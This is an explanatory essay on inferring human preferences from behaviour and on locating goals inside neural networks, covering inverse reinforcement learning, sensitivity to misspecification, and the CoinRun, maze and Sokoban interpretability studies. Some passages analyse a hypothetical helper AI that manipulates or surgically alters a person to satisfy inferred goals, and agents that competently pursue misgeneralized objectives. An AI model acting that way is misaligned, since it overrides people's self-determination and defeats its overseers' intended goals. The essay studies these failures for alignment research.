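The model assumes that every agent is at least as likely to choose what it currently values more. This excludes the sign-flipped twins, and the small set of planners does not include one that simply returns the observed policy. Several explanations remain possible, such as noise and naivety for Alice's walk. The experiments test whether the model agrees with people, but agreement is weaker evidence for the model if people are wrong about each other. Evans and colleagues wanted to find a standard other than human judgement.

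A known bias, like random errors, can make a person's goal easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour does not show which one they prefer. An optimist risks the fall and heads for the larger one.

An observer may struggle to identify optimism as the bias behind a person's behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, a common error called the planning fallacy. An observer that considers only hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. A machine trying to help might then delete the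 draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

### A learned planner

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of choosing it from a list. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, taking a map and a reward function and returning a policy. Once the network imitates how a person plans, one can hold it fixed and adjust the reward function until the network reproduces the person's behaviour.

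Since a planner can be any function, inferring one from behaviour still requires assumptions. The first is that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This rules out someone who changes how they plan from one maze to the next, but it doesn't rule out the sign-flipped twin, who can work against their own goals in every maze. Each of the two methods therefore adds a further assumption. The first method assumes that the observer knows what the person wants in some tasks, so it learns the planner from those tasks and applies it to the rest. The second assumes that the person is nearly rational. The network begins by imitating a perfect planner, and training then adjusts the planner and the reward function together.

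Under the first method, the observer might watch the person with the snack do a task in which everyone agrees that the person's goal is to earn money. If the person takes small sums and misses larger ones available a step later, the observer has a reason to accept reading B. This rules out the twin as long as the observer is right about what the person wants in that task.

The tests used simulated people in 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares had positive or negative rewards. There were six planners: a perfect one, one limited to nearby rewards, naive and sophisticated discounters, and two that overestimated or underestimated how likely a move was to have its usual result. Each also had a version with Boltzmann noise. Every method received 8,000 policies, and the first method was also given the rewards behind 7,000 of them. Shah and colleagues scored an inferred reward function by planning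 perfectly for it and measuring how much of the available true reward the resulting plan earned. The table gives average percentages calculated from their results for each simulated person.

| Method | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume a perfect planner | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Assume a Boltzmann planner | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
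| Start near rationality and learn both together | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Learn both together from a random start | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions overall. But for the six people without noise, the learning methods did no better on average than assuming a perfect planner, even though five of those people were biased. Most of the gain came from not having to know in advance whether someone's choices were noisy. Learning an actual bias helped most clearly with the noisy discounters, for whom the method with known rewards earned about 98 per cent and the Boltzmann assumption about 76 per cent.

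The networks were also imperfect planners. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact calculation of perfect planning, the inferred rewards earned 98 per cent for the perfect planner, against about 87 per cent for the learned versions. They concluded that the loss from using a network was much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their detailed results are more favourable to learning, because the exact calculation depended heavily on having the right kind of person. It averaged 96 per cent for people without noise but only 48 per cent for people with it.

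The method in the last row of the table started with no assumption about rationality. Its inferred rewards were nearly useless, but its planner and rewards together predicted behaviour best. In new mazes, they predicted 72 per cent of the perfect planner's moves, against 64 per cent for the version that started near rationality. The exact calculation recovered the best rewards but predicted only 26 per cent of the moves, partly because several moves are often equally good. An engineer who chose the method with the most accurate predictions would therefore have chosen the one that learned least about the rewards.

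These experiments used simple mazes and simulated people, as Shah and colleagues point out, and real people may use different shortcuts for different tasks. For example, someone who chooses snacks carelessly may still be careful with money. Schwarzer and colleagues' 2025 method has the same limitation.

### Testimony and shared judgement

People also comment on what they do. Someone who says "I should be exercising" from the sofa seems to be saying that staying there is a mistake. If the person in the example said "I should have gone to work" after every snack, most listeners would take it as support for reading B.

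A complete policy includes what people say, however, so the theorem that every reward function fits every policy covers speech too. Under reading A, the person might say it to sound hard-working. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) extends this to everything people have written about their own minds. One of the simplest explanations of all that writing is that people are fully rational and their words are "speech acts", chosen for their effect, as a dishonest politician's are. Observing how every other human being behaves would not rule this explanation out. An observer can use a remark as evidence about the split between planner and reward only by first assuming how remarks relate to that split, for example that people who say "I should" are usually reporting a goal they have failed to pursue.

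Armstrong describes an optimistic case in which a few such assumptions are enough. Somebody labels some examples, such as that a particular case of anchoring is a bias, that people are at least weakly rational, and that people often fail to consider actions they have never come across. A machine uses these to form rough categories of preference, belief and bias. It can then refine the categories by using psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels as information about people's minds.

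In the pessimistic case, the categories overlap too much for a few examples to separate them. Armstrong thinks anchoring is formally close to a preference of taste and quite unlike racial bias or hindsight bias. Moral concern about purity seems to reuse part of the emotion of disgust. The machine might then classify the labelled examples correctly but go wrong soon afterwards. It would treat a psychology paper as just more human behaviour that it could have predicted. More intelligence would not help, just as it does not help an image classifier trained on wrong or ambiguous labels.

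Experiments can help show which possibility is closer to the truth. If people label a thousand cases, one can train a machine on 900 and check whether its answers match theirs on the other 100. Shared judgement is useful because anyone can check a prediction that most people would call someone's snack a mistake, even though nobody can observe whether it was one. But people may disagree about the cases that matter most, and the observer still has to assume that their verdict is the one to follow.

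A commenter on Armstrong's essay suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of, and Armstrong found the suggestion useful. People seem to discount the future less when they judge a plan than when they act. Suppose the person takes the snack but, when somebody describes both mornings to them, approves of going to work. If their preferences are the same in both situations and only their biases differ, the difference between acting and approving must come from bias. This would exclude reading A, but not the possibility that the person really prefers the snack and approves of work because that sounds respectable. The commenter accepted that the method would still need some labels, and thought that experiments could show how many fewer it needed.

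Armstrong calls the way an observer splits behaviour into preferences and rationality the preference stance. Observers take it to find out what would satisfy something's goals, whereas they take Dennett's intentional stance to predict what it will do. Empathy leads people to take much the same preference stance towards one another. A machine without that empathy might predict everyone perfectly and still conclude that people are fully rational, and Armstrong thinks it would not be wrong. That view assumes there is no further fact about what people want, which anyone who regards wants as states of the mind would dispute.

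Armstrong and Mindermann draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same agreement between people. The theorem applies to human observers too, yet they often reach similar judgments about each other, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and did not come from observation alone. If researchers could state a small set of these assumptions, a machine could infer the rest from data.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

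No model of a person's planning will be exactly right, so it matters how quickly the inferred reward function gets worse as the model does. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first asked when an observer who assumes the wrong planner would still infer a reward function with the correct optimal policies.

The Boltzmann planner did fairly well. An observer who assumes it will find the right best policies if, in each state, the real planner has some chance of taking every action and takes the best actions most often. The person's errors can otherwise vary widely. Misjudging the amount of noise leaves even the ranking of all policies unchanged. An observer who assumes a perfect planner gets no such guarantee if the person is imperfect in any way.

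Assuming a Boltzmann planner rules out Reading B, because in that reading the person takes the snack every time even though the office is better for them. The assumption therefore accounts for occasional mistakes much better than habitual ones.

These guarantees also require the observer to know the person's discount factor and how the environment works. According to the 2022 paper, a small error in either would presumably do little harm. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that this is not guaranteed. They measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the real one, no standard planner guarantees an error below 0.5. The same is true if the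 person plans with transition probabilities other than those the observer assumes, for example because the person is wrong about the road.

A variation on the snack example shows how a small error can do this. Suppose the person enjoys being at the office whatever they do there. The snack is worth 91 to them, collecting the pay is worth 100, and leaving without it is worth 99. They are a Boltzmann planner with λ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. At the start, the office is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90, one less than the snack, so they take the snack on 73 per cent of mornings.

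An observer who knows what the office is worth but assumes a discount factor of 0.88 values it at only 88 at the start. To explain the same 73 per cent, the observer infers that the snack is worth 89. The table compares the true and inferred rewards, using the correct discount factor for both.

| Plan | Value under the true rewards | Value under the inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Take the snack | 91 | 89 |
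| Go to the office and collect the pay | 90 | 90 |
| Go to the office and leave without it | 89.1 | 89.1 |

The snack has gone from the best plan to the worst. A helper who plans with these inferred rewards and the correct discount factor will drive the person to the office every morning. (A helper who kept using 0.88 would still leave them alone. The theorem covers comparisons made with either discount factor, but it needs other examples for that case.)

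The error in the value of the snack is the error in the discount factor times the value of being at the office, or 0.02 × 100 = 2. An error of 0.0002 would have the same effect if the office rewards were around 10,000 and still differed by only 1, so no error is small enough to be safe for every reward function. With the smaller figures used earlier, where being at the office was worth 2.30, an error of 0.02 changes the value of the snack by less than 0.05.

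The worst cases therefore involve large rewards that nearly cancel. An observer who could rule these out might get a guarantee, and Skalse and Abate suggest looking for restrictions of this kind. For instance, if only one transition in the environment carries any reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are best. But the observer then has to make another assumption about the person, that their real reward function satisfies the restriction.

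Errors in the observed policy cause similar trouble. Skalse and Abate prove that if a planner's policies change continuously with the rewards, as a Boltzmann planner's do, then no limit on the size of these errors, however small, guarantees a difference below 1. Someone who takes the snack on 50.1 per cent of mornings slightly prefers it to the office, while someone who takes it on 49.9 per cent slightly prefers the office. An observer who has watched for only a few months can easily confuse the two and infer the wrong ranking. Neither person cares much where they end up, but this is still the largest possible error under the measure, because the overall size of the rewards is left out. The result matters less to a helper who knows that the stakes are small.

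The theorems show that an observer cannot rely on a nearly right model, but not how often such a model fails. In Shah and colleagues' mazes, assuming a perfect planner worked almost as well for biased people without noise as for a perfect planner. When the planner was perfect except for Boltzmann noise, the rewards inferred under the same assumption earned less than 9 per cent of what was available. These results suggest that how rational a person is matters less than whether the model still works despite their particular mistakes.

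### When the helper can change the person

A helper who can alter the person's behaviour faces a different problem, because changing the person can make some goals easier to satisfy. Armstrong and Mindermann model a helper who can either leave someone alone or make them follow any policy the helper chooses. The method might be propaganda, drugs or, at the extreme, brain surgery. The person's policy covers every situation, including the one after surgery, so the helper knows in advance how they will behave.

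Suppose the surgery would make someone hum all day while they go about their business. Armstrong and Mindermann's construction gives three compatible readings of this person.

| Planner | What the person wants | What the surgery does |
|---|---|---|
| Rational with or without surgery | Their usual goals if left alone, humming if altered | Gives them a new goal, which they pursue rationally |
| Rational if left alone, fixed on humming if altered | Their usual goals if left alone, humming if altered | Overrides their planning, and by coincidence makes them do what they now want |
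| Rational if left alone, fixed on humming if altered | Their usual goals in both cases | Overrides their planning and makes them neglect what they want |

A person who was rational in both cases and kept their usual goals would not start humming, so the policy rules out that combination. The third reading is the natural one. The first is like the reasoning of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they really like the product.

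The helper may give the third reading a high probability and still operate. Let ε be the combined probability of the first two readings, in which the altered person wants to hum. Leaving the person alone has the value V*_R, the best that they can do for their usual goals R. Operating has the expected value

ε × V*_hum + (1 − ε) × V_R^hum

where V*_hum is the value of humming to someone who wants to hum, and V_R^hum is how well the humming person does by their usual goals.

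Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. The person's usual goals are difficult, and the person earns an average reward of 0.30 a day from them. Humming is easy and would earn the full 1 if the person wanted to hum, but it is slightly distracting and lowers the average from the usual goals to 0.295. If ε is 1 per cent, operating has an expected reward of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.295 = 0.302, slightly more than 0.30, so the helper operates even though it is 99 per cent sure that the person doesn't want to hum.

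With rewards limited in this way, an unlikely goal wins only if pursuing it does little harm to the likely one. *Pascal's mugging in reward learning* considers what happens without a limit. The helper can choose the altered person's goal, so it looks for the one with the largest achievable value, Ω. Roughly speaking, it operates whenever

ε × Ω > V*_R

If humming could be worth 1,000, a probability of 1 per cent would add 10 to the expected value, and the helper would operate on the person even if they never achieved anything else again. The problem is named after Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which someone gives in to a stranger's absurd demand because the stranger promises an enormous reward. Even a trivial goal can cause this problem if it is easy to satisfy. One example from the discussion of the essay is the goal of not eating, which an altered person could satisfy far more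 completely than anyone can satisfy ordinary human goals.

Dividing every reward function by the best value anyone could achieve for it might remedy this problem. In the example with limited rewards, the usual goals then have a best value of 1 instead of 0.30. Operating is worth about 0.98 and leaving the person alone about 0.99, so the helper no longer operates. *Pascal's mugging in reward learning* mentions this remedy but doubts that it always works. If the helper rescales only once, at the start, the scale may become unsuitable as the helper learns more. If it keeps rescaling, it may make plans it later abandons, much as Alice did.

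Rescaling also doesn't address the case where a helper is right about what the person wants. Under reading B, an operation that gave the person foresight would save them the regret of 0.6, and this doesn't depend on any unlikely goals. A lift to the office would save them the same regret, but they would need one every morning. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from them. They acknowledge that their formalism does not yet include ideas such as mental integrity or self-determination.

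If the person's reward function included a strong enough wish not to be altered, the helper would not operate. Protests before the operation would be evidence of such a wish. But the person might be grateful afterwards, and the policy contains both the protests and the gratitude, so the helper needs a further assumption about which to believe.

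## What the inside of a system adds

An algorithm is the procedure a system uses to choose each action, and many algorithms can compute the same policy. In the snack example, one program could store the rewards of reading A and look ahead to the end of the episode. Another could store the rewards of reading B and compare only the next rewards. A third could be a list with two entries, "snack" and "collect". Nobody could tell these programs apart by watching them, but anyone who read their code would find a low reward for pay in the first, a high one in the second and no rewards in the third.

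Nobody can yet work out a person's algorithm by examining their brain. With an artificial neural network, researchers can record every number the network computes and change any of them. They can therefore try replacing the goal to see what the same planner does with a new one, which is impossible with a person.

### Two programs for Alice

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the difference between a policy and an algorithm with a hand of Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which players combine their own cards with shared ones. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards include a third king and two tens, so she has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is one of the 990 pairs of cards he might have, but he has been playing very confidently. Rather than fold and give up the money already staked, Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare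 hands.

She may want the money, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large sum. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other.

Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each Alice. The money-seeking program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 1/2. The other estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 1/2. Both call here, because the cards suggest she will almost certainly win and Bob's confidence suggests she will lose. Someone who read the program could tell which Alice was playing, although the call fits both.

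The two programs make the same move in this hand but have different policies. If Bob looked hesitant, the money-seeker would still call and the other Alice would fold. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that we could learn what a human Alice wants by watching her in other circumstances, such as when she knows Bob's cards. But they add that people who judge each other this way already rely on many normative assumptions.

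A small change produces two programs that make the same choice on every hand. Suppose Alice wants Bob to win but wrongly believes that the weaker hand wins. Her program computes the probability q that her hand is the stronger one, treats 1 − q as her chance of winning, and calls if this is below 1/2. That happens exactly when q is above 1/2, which is when the money-seeker calls.

| Alice's cards | Bob's manner | Wants money, reads the cards | Wants Bob to win, reads Bob | Wants Bob to win, has the rules backwards |
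|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Confident | call | call | call |
| Strong | Hesitant | call | fold | call |
| Weak | Confident | fold | call | fold |
| Weak | Hesitant | fold | fold | fold |

### Whether the goal is a further fact

If the money-seeker and the Alice with the rules backwards really have different goals, no function of the policy alone can return the goal. The two Alices have the same policy, so any such function must return the same goal for both and be wrong about at least one of them.

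This goes further than the theorem that every reward function fits every policy, which left open whether some rule might always pick the right reward function. A rule could still be right most of the time, since people who want money are much more common than people who want to lose but misunderstand the game.

A behaviourist would deny that the two Alices have different goals. On this view, a goal is a pattern in what a system does, so two systems that would act alike in every situation have the same goals, and the table describes one policy in two ways. *Goal Misgeneralization* uses this kind of definition for practical purposes. It counts a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well, whether or not anything inside the model represents the goal.

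The behaviourist's case is stronger when we consider Alice's whole life rather than one card game. Her complete policy includes what she says when Bob loses and what she does after somebody explains the rules. To match the money-seeking Alice everywhere, the other Alice would have to keep her mistaken belief through every correction and never look disappointed, and it hardly seems right to call that a belief.

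Rajcic and Søgaard give two more reasons not to identify goals with inner workings. Two systems, or even one system at different times, can seek cheese through different mechanisms, so a definition based on one mechanism would miss the goal they share. A goal can also depend on the world outside the system. A mouse may be looking for cheese although it is aware only of looking for something yellow, and an astronaut travelling to the Evening Star is travelling to Venus, because they are the same planet.

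These arguments show that a goal is not a mechanism, but the mechanism may still be evidence of the goal. The two programs share a policy, but they would respond differently if somebody changed one of their parts. If a programmer gave both of them the correct order of hands, the money-seeker would play as before and the other Alice would start folding her strong hands.

A behaviourist can answer that the corrected program is a new system with a new policy. That is true, but developers often change their systems, and one of the main reasons for splitting a policy was to predict what a system would do with better abilities. Someone who only wants that prediction has a reason to look inside the system, even if they think there is no fact about which goal was real.

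### Labels inside a program

Reading a program reveals a goal only if the reader knows what its parts stand for. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their reading of the poker programs assumes that variables with names such as "card estimate" mean what their names suggest. A programmer could swap all the names without changing how the program runs. The question of what connects a symbol inside a system to something outside it is called the symbol-grounding problem.

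The interpretation of the program with the rules backwards depends on how one number is labelled. The program computes 1 − q and calls if the result is below 1/2. If 1 − q is Alice's estimate of her own chance of winning, she wants to lose and misunderstands the game. If it is her estimate of Bob's chance, she understands the game and wants to win. The code is the same in both cases, so a reader would have to find out what else Alice does with the number. If she also used it to answer "Do you think you'll win?", that would support the first interpretation, provided her answers are sincere.

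A trained network has no variable names, so researchers have to work out what its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) stand for. They can train a probe, a small model that predicts some fact, such as the position of an object, from the activations. They can also change the activations and see whether the network acts differently. A probe can show that the network contains some information, but only changing the activations can show that the network uses it.

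### The coin and the wall

Some of the first networks that researchers examined for a misplaced goal played simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun. The character in this game starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, so "reach the coin" and "go right" fitted the agent's behaviour equally well. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

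The trained agent still collects many coins by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), it got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, while a baseline that cycled at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

The evidence so far comes from behaviour, so an observer with the complete policy would already have it. Langosco and colleagues then examined a second output of the network, the critic, which is an obvious place to look for the agent's goal. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the learning of the actor, which chooses the moves. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

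The researchers next made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so if maximising that estimate were the agent's goal, the agent should have stopped there or turned back. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The actor and the critic had each learned its own substitute for the coin, so although they are separate parts, they are not a planner and its goal.

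### Moving the target in a maze

Langosco and colleagues also trained a network to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right-hand corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. Always guessing that the network would go to the cheese was right 71.4 per cent of the time, and a prediction based on three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time.

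One of the three was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after the researchers accounted for the walking distance. A planner that weighed the cheese against the effort of reaching it would not depend on a distance that ignores walls. The network seems to pursue the cheese more readily when the cheese looks close.

The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze. The researchers found eleven channels whose activations track the cheese. To test these channels, they replaced the activations with ones recorded in another maze. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11 per cent. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, though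 not only, through the position of the cheese.

Mini and colleagues then raised a single activation, out of 32,768, to a large positive value. Without any retraining, the network often headed for the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It still found its way along the corridors, so the change was close to giving the same planner a new goal.

The control was only partial. In 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, they measured the typical per-step probability that the network took the direct route to a chosen square. It averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. The network would have taken some of those steps anyway, because squares near its usual route to the corner were the easiest targets. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

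Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations. But one could also call them beliefs about where the cheese is, because after an edit the network behaves as if the cheese had moved. On that reading, the edit changed a belief, which belongs to the planner, and left the goal of finding cheese unchanged. These experiments can't easily distinguish the two readings, because training gave the network no use for the cheese's position except to go there.

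### Planning in Sokoban

More recent work has found something that looks like a planner in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no planning procedure built in.

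They probed the network for concepts useful in planning and examined how plans form in its activations. They then intervened on the plans and confirmed that the plans affect what the network does. The plans appeared during training at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra computation before a move. The network's planning procedure strongly resembled a parallel bidirectional search, which works forwards from the present position and backwards from the goal along several paths at once.

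This bears on the objection that only a system that predicts the consequences of its moves has a reward function. Behaviour alone could not show whether a system makes such predictions, but Bush and colleagues' interventions are good evidence that this network comes close to doing so.

The Sokoban evidence is mainly about the planner. Changing a plan for an ordinary Sokoban puzzle does not show that the same search would work for a different goal, such as pushing every box into a corner, because the goal may be built into the search. Editing the maze network revealed more about whether the target can change while the navigation stays the same than about how the network chooses a route.

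### A language model's map and plan

Arghal and colleagues combined their behavioural tests of GPT-OSS-20B with probes of its activations. They recorded these just before and just after the model reasoned about its next move, and trained the probes to predict the contents of every grid square.

A simple linear probe correctly identified 39.1 per cent of squares in the 11-by-11 grids, and a more flexible one 75.7 per cent. The flexible probe's map was blurred around the goal. It identified the goal square between 83 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on grid size, but also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. The square it scored as most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the real one, even in the largest grids. It was less accurate at identifying walls. The gap between the two probes calls for some caution, because a flexible probe can compute part of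 the map itself, and its success does not show that the model uses a map in the same form.

Other probes tried to predict the next ten moves together. The best of them got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model had reasoned and 66 per cent after, against 25 per cent for guessing. From the activations before reasoning, it got the first five moves all correct 7.3 per cent of the time, while guessing would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. Longer plans and the map were harder to recover after reasoning, and accuracy on the map fell from 75 to 60 per cent. Reasoning seems to replace a rough picture of the whole route with a clearer choice of the next step.

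The interventions were less successful. The researchers inserted activations recorded on a grid where the agent or the goal was in another place. Doing this in one layer, at the positions in the text where they had trained the probes, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, in the text describing the grid or immediately before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is much like showing it another grid, so this does not isolate a goal. Arghal and colleagues say establishing a causal link remains an open problem.

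Their probes also locate the square labelled as the goal in the prompt. A model can represent where that square is without being directed towards it, just as the maze network's channels might represent the cheese without representing a desire for it. The goal and planner are therefore less clearly separable in the language model than in the maze network.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can find goals at all. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

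That conclusion seems too strong. Running a network on a few examples from each task would presumably show which task it had learned. The weights determine its answers, so they must contain this information in a form the probes failed to use. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the choice of probe might explain the failure. Their result is better evidence against expecting one probe to recognise the same goal in many separately trained networks. Mini and colleagues avoided that difficulty by studying the activations of a single network in detail.

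### Failures of capability and failures of objective

*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) describes two ways a system can go wrong in an unfamiliar situation. It may break down, or it may competently achieve the wrong objective. Mikulik suggests rating capability and alignment separately, because more capability is no improvement when the objective is wrong, but adds that there is no obvious way to measure either.

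The agent in *Goal Misgeneralization* that kept following its partner along a wrong path failed in the second way. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck. Following the partner was worse, because it earned the agent a reward well below 0, while an agent that does nothing usually ends with about 0.

This way of sorting failures assumes that the system has a planner and a goal. In the discussion under *2-D Robustness*, a commenter gave the example of robots that search for a good path and do badly in a new setting because the search fails. *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control* (Jain, Chan and colleagues, 2021) gives some toy examples. The commenter admitted that one could instead infer a reward function from the robot's behaviour and say that its objective had changed. But the engineers of such a robot wrote the objective and the search as separate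 pieces of code and know what each is for, so they have good reason to blame the search.

Another reader asked why anyone should use two ratings if a policy can't be decomposed. The commenter replied that Armstrong and Mindermann rule out decomposition only when there are no additional assumptions, and that people have additional information all the time. They can often tell incompetence from bad intentions, and researchers can vary a model's prompt or fine-tune it (train it a little further).

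*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al.) builds such experiments into its definitions. It provisionally defines a model as capable of a task if a little tuning, through a better prompt or brief training, makes it do the task well, where "a little" is relative to learning the task from scratch. A failure is one of objective if the model is capable of the intended task in the new situation but its behaviour fits a different goal.

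*Goal Misgeneralization* gives the example of Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers gave it ten worked examples of evaluating expressions with two unknown variables, in which the model asked the user for the value of each variable. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the right answer. Since it can do the sum, the paper attributes to it the goal of asking at least one question before it answers. But the model may equally have misunderstood what the user wanted. If a clearer prompt made it answer immediately, that would confirm its ability but not show whether the prompt had corrected a belief or changed a goal.

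Fine-tuning provides evidence that is not in the policy, because it shows how the system responds to being changed. A new prompt does not, because it is another situation that a complete policy already covers. The evidence from fine-tuning is useful only if a little training redirects skills the system already has instead of creating new ones, which is plausible when a few examples produce a large improvement. For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues varied the original training instead, and found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the levels made agents much better at going for it. Those agents learned from the mixture from the beginning, so the result does not show what the agent that ran past the coin could already do.

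Some proposals use only behaviour. Langosco and colleagues attribute a failure to the system's objective when the reward is low but Orseau and colleagues' method still classifies the system as an agent. In a small grid, the method correctly classified a policy that went to the goal's old position as an agent. It favoured "device" by about 14 to 1 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random when it started somewhere else. They warn that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments and that the prior over goals is hard to choose. A commenter on Mikulik's post suggested inferring a reward function from the failed behaviour, training a new system to score equally well on it, and using the number of training steps as a measure of capability. Inferring the reward function requires assuming a planner, and a function that rewards whatever the policy does would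 make even useless behaviour look skilful.

Probes offer another way to sort errors, since a move that is wrong in the real maze may be right on the system's internal map. In Arghal and colleagues' study, an average of 57.9 per cent of the language model's wrong moves were optimal on the map the probe recovered. The figure ranged from 88.4 per cent in mazes with few walls to 37.4 per cent in the densest ones. Arghal and colleagues attribute these errors to an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

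Some of the matches must be luck, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open grid, so many wrong moves will count as good on an inaccurate map. The real maze also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the recovered map did (87 per cent against 82.5 per cent). The map is therefore at best an incomplete account of what the model acts on.

The model goes out of its way for a useless key, which an inaccurate map of walls and positions would not obviously explain. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. The association could be a second goal or a bad planning habit. To find out which, researchers would need to locate it inside the model and change it, and they have not yet managed that even for the position of the goal square.
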